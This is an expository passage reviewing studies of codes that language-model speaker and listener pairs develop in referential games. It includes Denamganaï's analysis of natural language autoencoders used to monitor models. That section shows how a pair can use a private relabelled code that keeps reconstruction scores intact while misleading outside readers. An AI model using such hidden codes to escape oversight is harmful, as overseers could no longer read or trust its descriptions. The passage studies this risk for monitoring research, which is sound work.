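Networks that learn together from scratch can easily become alike. The speaker and listener of Anand and colleagues had much less opportunity to do so, because they were language models from different companies and their weights never changed. The speaker was GLM-5 and the listener was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A separate optimiser for each model read the records of that model's scored rounds and rewrote its prompt. The only information about a round that both models received was the message and whether the listener had chosen correctly.

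In the easier game, the speaker could use a block of three binary symbols for each of an object's four letters, and the listener chose from eight candidates. Chance accuracy was 0.125, but a listener could do much better without knowing the code. If an object contains the same letter twice, a code with one block per letter will repeat a block, so the listener can rule out candidates with a different pattern of repeats. Anand and colleagues simulated this strategy, which scored 0.589.

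With the optimised prompts, the pair scored 0.906 on objects that had not appeared in any earlier round, even without a record of those rounds. With the original prompts, they scored no more than 0.333. They scored only 0.451 when they also had no record of past rounds during optimisation. The record therefore helped them find a code, but they didn't need it to use the code afterwards.

The messages had the expected structure. Topsim was 0.472, which is 95 percent of what a perfect block code would score on the same objects. Posdis was 0.853, and the speaker used a letter's usual block 95 percent of the time.

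An outsider can read this code directly, because both prompts contain the same dictionary, in which b is ggg, z is ggm, n is gmg and so on. The speaker's dictionary numbers the letters in the order they appear in the speaker's instructions and writes each number in binary. The listener's instructions list the letters in a different order, so the listener couldn't have got the same dictionary just by numbering its own list.

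The listener's prompt told it to look first for an identical message in its record, and warned that the dictionary had been wrong at least once. But in the test with new objects and no record, the listener had no whole messages to look up, so its high score there is good evidence that it used the blocks.

The evidence that two different models found this structure independently is weaker, because by default Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote both prompts. It did so in separate jobs, without seeing the other side's rounds, but the same preference for simple binary codes could have shaped both.

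### When the listener misses the speaker's rule

In Anand and colleagues' harder game, messages were too short for separate blocks but long enough for a place-value code. The listener chose from 20 candidates, so chance accuracy was 0.050. Matching repeated letters would score 0.056, and the method from the easier game reached only 0.112.

The listener could follow a place-value rule but had trouble discovering one. When the researchers gave it the speaker's rule, its accuracy rose from 0.060 to 0.968. Three correctly identified objects are enough to single out one of the 5,760 possible place-value rules in 69 percent of cases. But the listener's record of the last 19 rounds contained an average of only 1.17 correct answers.

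The speaker was also unreliable. With the prompt from the most successful version, 124 of the 216 objects shared a message with another object. This can go unnoticed in a referential game because the listener may still guess correctly.

Anand and colleagues penalised speaker prompts that produced the same message for different objects, kept correct answers in the listener's record for longer, and optimised the speaker before the listener. The speaker then settled on a place-value rule in four of seven attempts. In one of the failures, one version of the speaker's prompt included the rule and the next version banned it. The listener had not started learning, so even correct messages had earned nothing, and the new prompt included the claim that no partner could work out such arithmetic.

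The listener then had to learn from a speaker that had settled on the rule.

| Model that rewrote the listener's prompt | Outcome | Runs | Average accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Partly learned | 9 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fully learned | 1 | 0.878 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fully learned | 4 | 0.873 |

In one partly successful run, the listener's prompt divided the message into blocks of three, three and two symbols, as if each block stood for a letter, but the messages actually followed a place-value rule. The speaker's messages were just as regular as those in the successful runs, so a score based only on the messages would not have detected this mismatch.

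A different pair of models failed in a similar way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the speaker, followed a place-value rule perfectly and gave every object its own message, but with GLM-5 as the listener, the pair scored only 0.136.

### Shared boards and private notebooks

Two language models can communicate successfully even when they keep different kinds of records of the same code. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) studied how memory affects the codes that two copies of GPT-5.4-mini develop over 200 rounds. The world had only eight objects, which differed in colour, shape and size, and the listener chose from four candidates, so chance accuracy was 0.25.

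Both models always saw the last 20 rounds. In some versions, each could also keep a private notebook and rewrite it after every round. In another, both could read a public board where the game recorded which messages had worked. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds of three runs.

| Memory | Possible messages | Accuracy | Topsim | Objects that shared a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public board | 27 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 25% |
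| Private notebooks | 27 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 25% |
| Last 20 rounds only | 27 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 75% |
| Private notebooks | 25 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Last 20 rounds only | 25 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 63% |

The models with a public board had the most explicit common convention, since the speaker and listener read it from the same list, but their code had no measurable structure because the board paired whole messages with objects. The models without a board or notebook had the highest topsim, but most of their objects had the same usual message as another object. They did as well as they did because the listener could use the four candidates to work out which object was meant.

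The differences in topsim are uncertain because each average comes from three runs and the score varied widely between runs. Still, accuracy and structure don't have to rise together.

One run with notebooks shows especially clearly that a pair can share a convention without sharing its structure. The speaker's notebook gave separate symbols to red, blue, circle, square and small, and included an instruction to send the colour and shape, adding size only if necessary. The listener's notebook only listed whole messages and their objects. The pair still reached 0.88 accuracy.

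Colour and shape alone would have allowed an accuracy of about 0.79 with four different candidates, so the speaker may sometimes have used size to rule out the remaining alternative. An analyst who read only the speaker's notebook would have correctly called the code compositional, but the listener recorded it as a list. With only eight objects, the listener had little need for a compositional record, and the study had no held-out combinations on which the list would have failed.

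### Codes that only a partner can read

When a code uses ordinary words, an outsider may be able to read it without training but may also misunderstand it. Denamganaï studied this problem in natural language autoencoders, which are meant to help people monitor language models. The speaker receives an activation, a list of numbers from inside a language model, and describes it in English. The listener has to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Researchers usually judge the system by the accuracy of the reconstruction.

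Denamganaï proved that a good reconstruction can't guarantee that anyone else will understand the descriptions. Let S be the speaker and L the listener, and let σ be a rule that replaces every possible text with another, never using the same replacement twice. If the speaker applies σ to everything it writes and the listener undoes σ before reading, the result for an activation x is

L(σ⁻¹(σ(S(x)))) = L(S(x)).

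Every reconstruction stays the same, and so does every score that depends only on the reconstructions. But if σ swaps "trademark" and "copyright", for instance, an outsider who doesn't know about σ will think a conversation about trademarks was about copyright. Denamganaï's second result is that relabelling the texts changes an outsider's score exactly as much as scrambling the outsider's understanding of the original texts would. How well an outsider can read the descriptions therefore depends on how well its interpretation matches the pair's convention.

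The same argument applies to invented codes. Suppose the speaker of the slot language swaps the symbols 0 and 1 throughout. Posdis is still 1, and a fresh listener can learn the new version as easily as the old one. Only a listener who already knew the old meanings would be misled. If σ instead reassigns whole messages at random, the slot language becomes arbitrary, and a fresh listener can no longer work out new combinations.

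The proof doesn't show that real systems drift into private codes. Their training starts from ordinary English descriptions, and descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction might usually be readable. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which one system started from implausible descriptions, and its reconstructions still explained 68 percent of the variance in activations, compared with 70 percent for the standard system. Judges found only 0.7 percent of the first system's claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the standard system.

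Denamganaï then tested how much outsiders could learn from the descriptions. The activations came from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, as they processed about a hundred conversations. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and made up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. A different language model tried to pick the true account. In an easier test, the wrong candidates were accurate accounts of other conversations.

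The table shows the judge's scores for Qwen, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The judge can sometimes recognise false accounts without any evidence, so Denamganaï also gave it material from the wrong conversation to establish a baseline. The gain is the improvement over this baseline when the judge had the right material, as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect score.

| What the judge read | Picking the right conversation | Picking the true account | Baseline for the true account | Gain |
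|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the activation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12% |
| The conversation itself | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |

The descriptions usually made clear which conversation they came from, but they did little to help separate true claims from similar false ones. For Gemma the gain was 26 percent, still far below what the judge achieved by reading the conversation. As in a referential game, success depends on how similar the wrong candidates are. Denamganaï predicted this result because nothing in the training requires a description to rule out a particular alternative.

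The activations may already have lacked some of the missing detail. A simple linear decoder that read them directly gained only 17 percent, and gained nothing significant when the true account was paraphrased. A more powerful decoder might have found more of it.

A private code between speaker and listener could also have caused the poor results, so Denamganaï tested for one by swapping listeners. Gemma's listener had never trained with Qwen's speaker, but it could turn both a description and a candidate account into numbers and compare them. It gained 18.1 percent on Qwen's descriptions, while Qwen's own listener gained 17.8 percent, so training with the speaker gave Qwen's listener no advantage.

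In the opposite swap, by contrast, Gemma's own listener gained 12 percentage points more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's listener did, which suggests that this pair had some private conventions. But when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, Qwen's listener did better by 18 points, and Denamganaï couldn't explain why. Since both systems had trouble separating true accounts from similar false ones, private conventions are unlikely to be the main reason.
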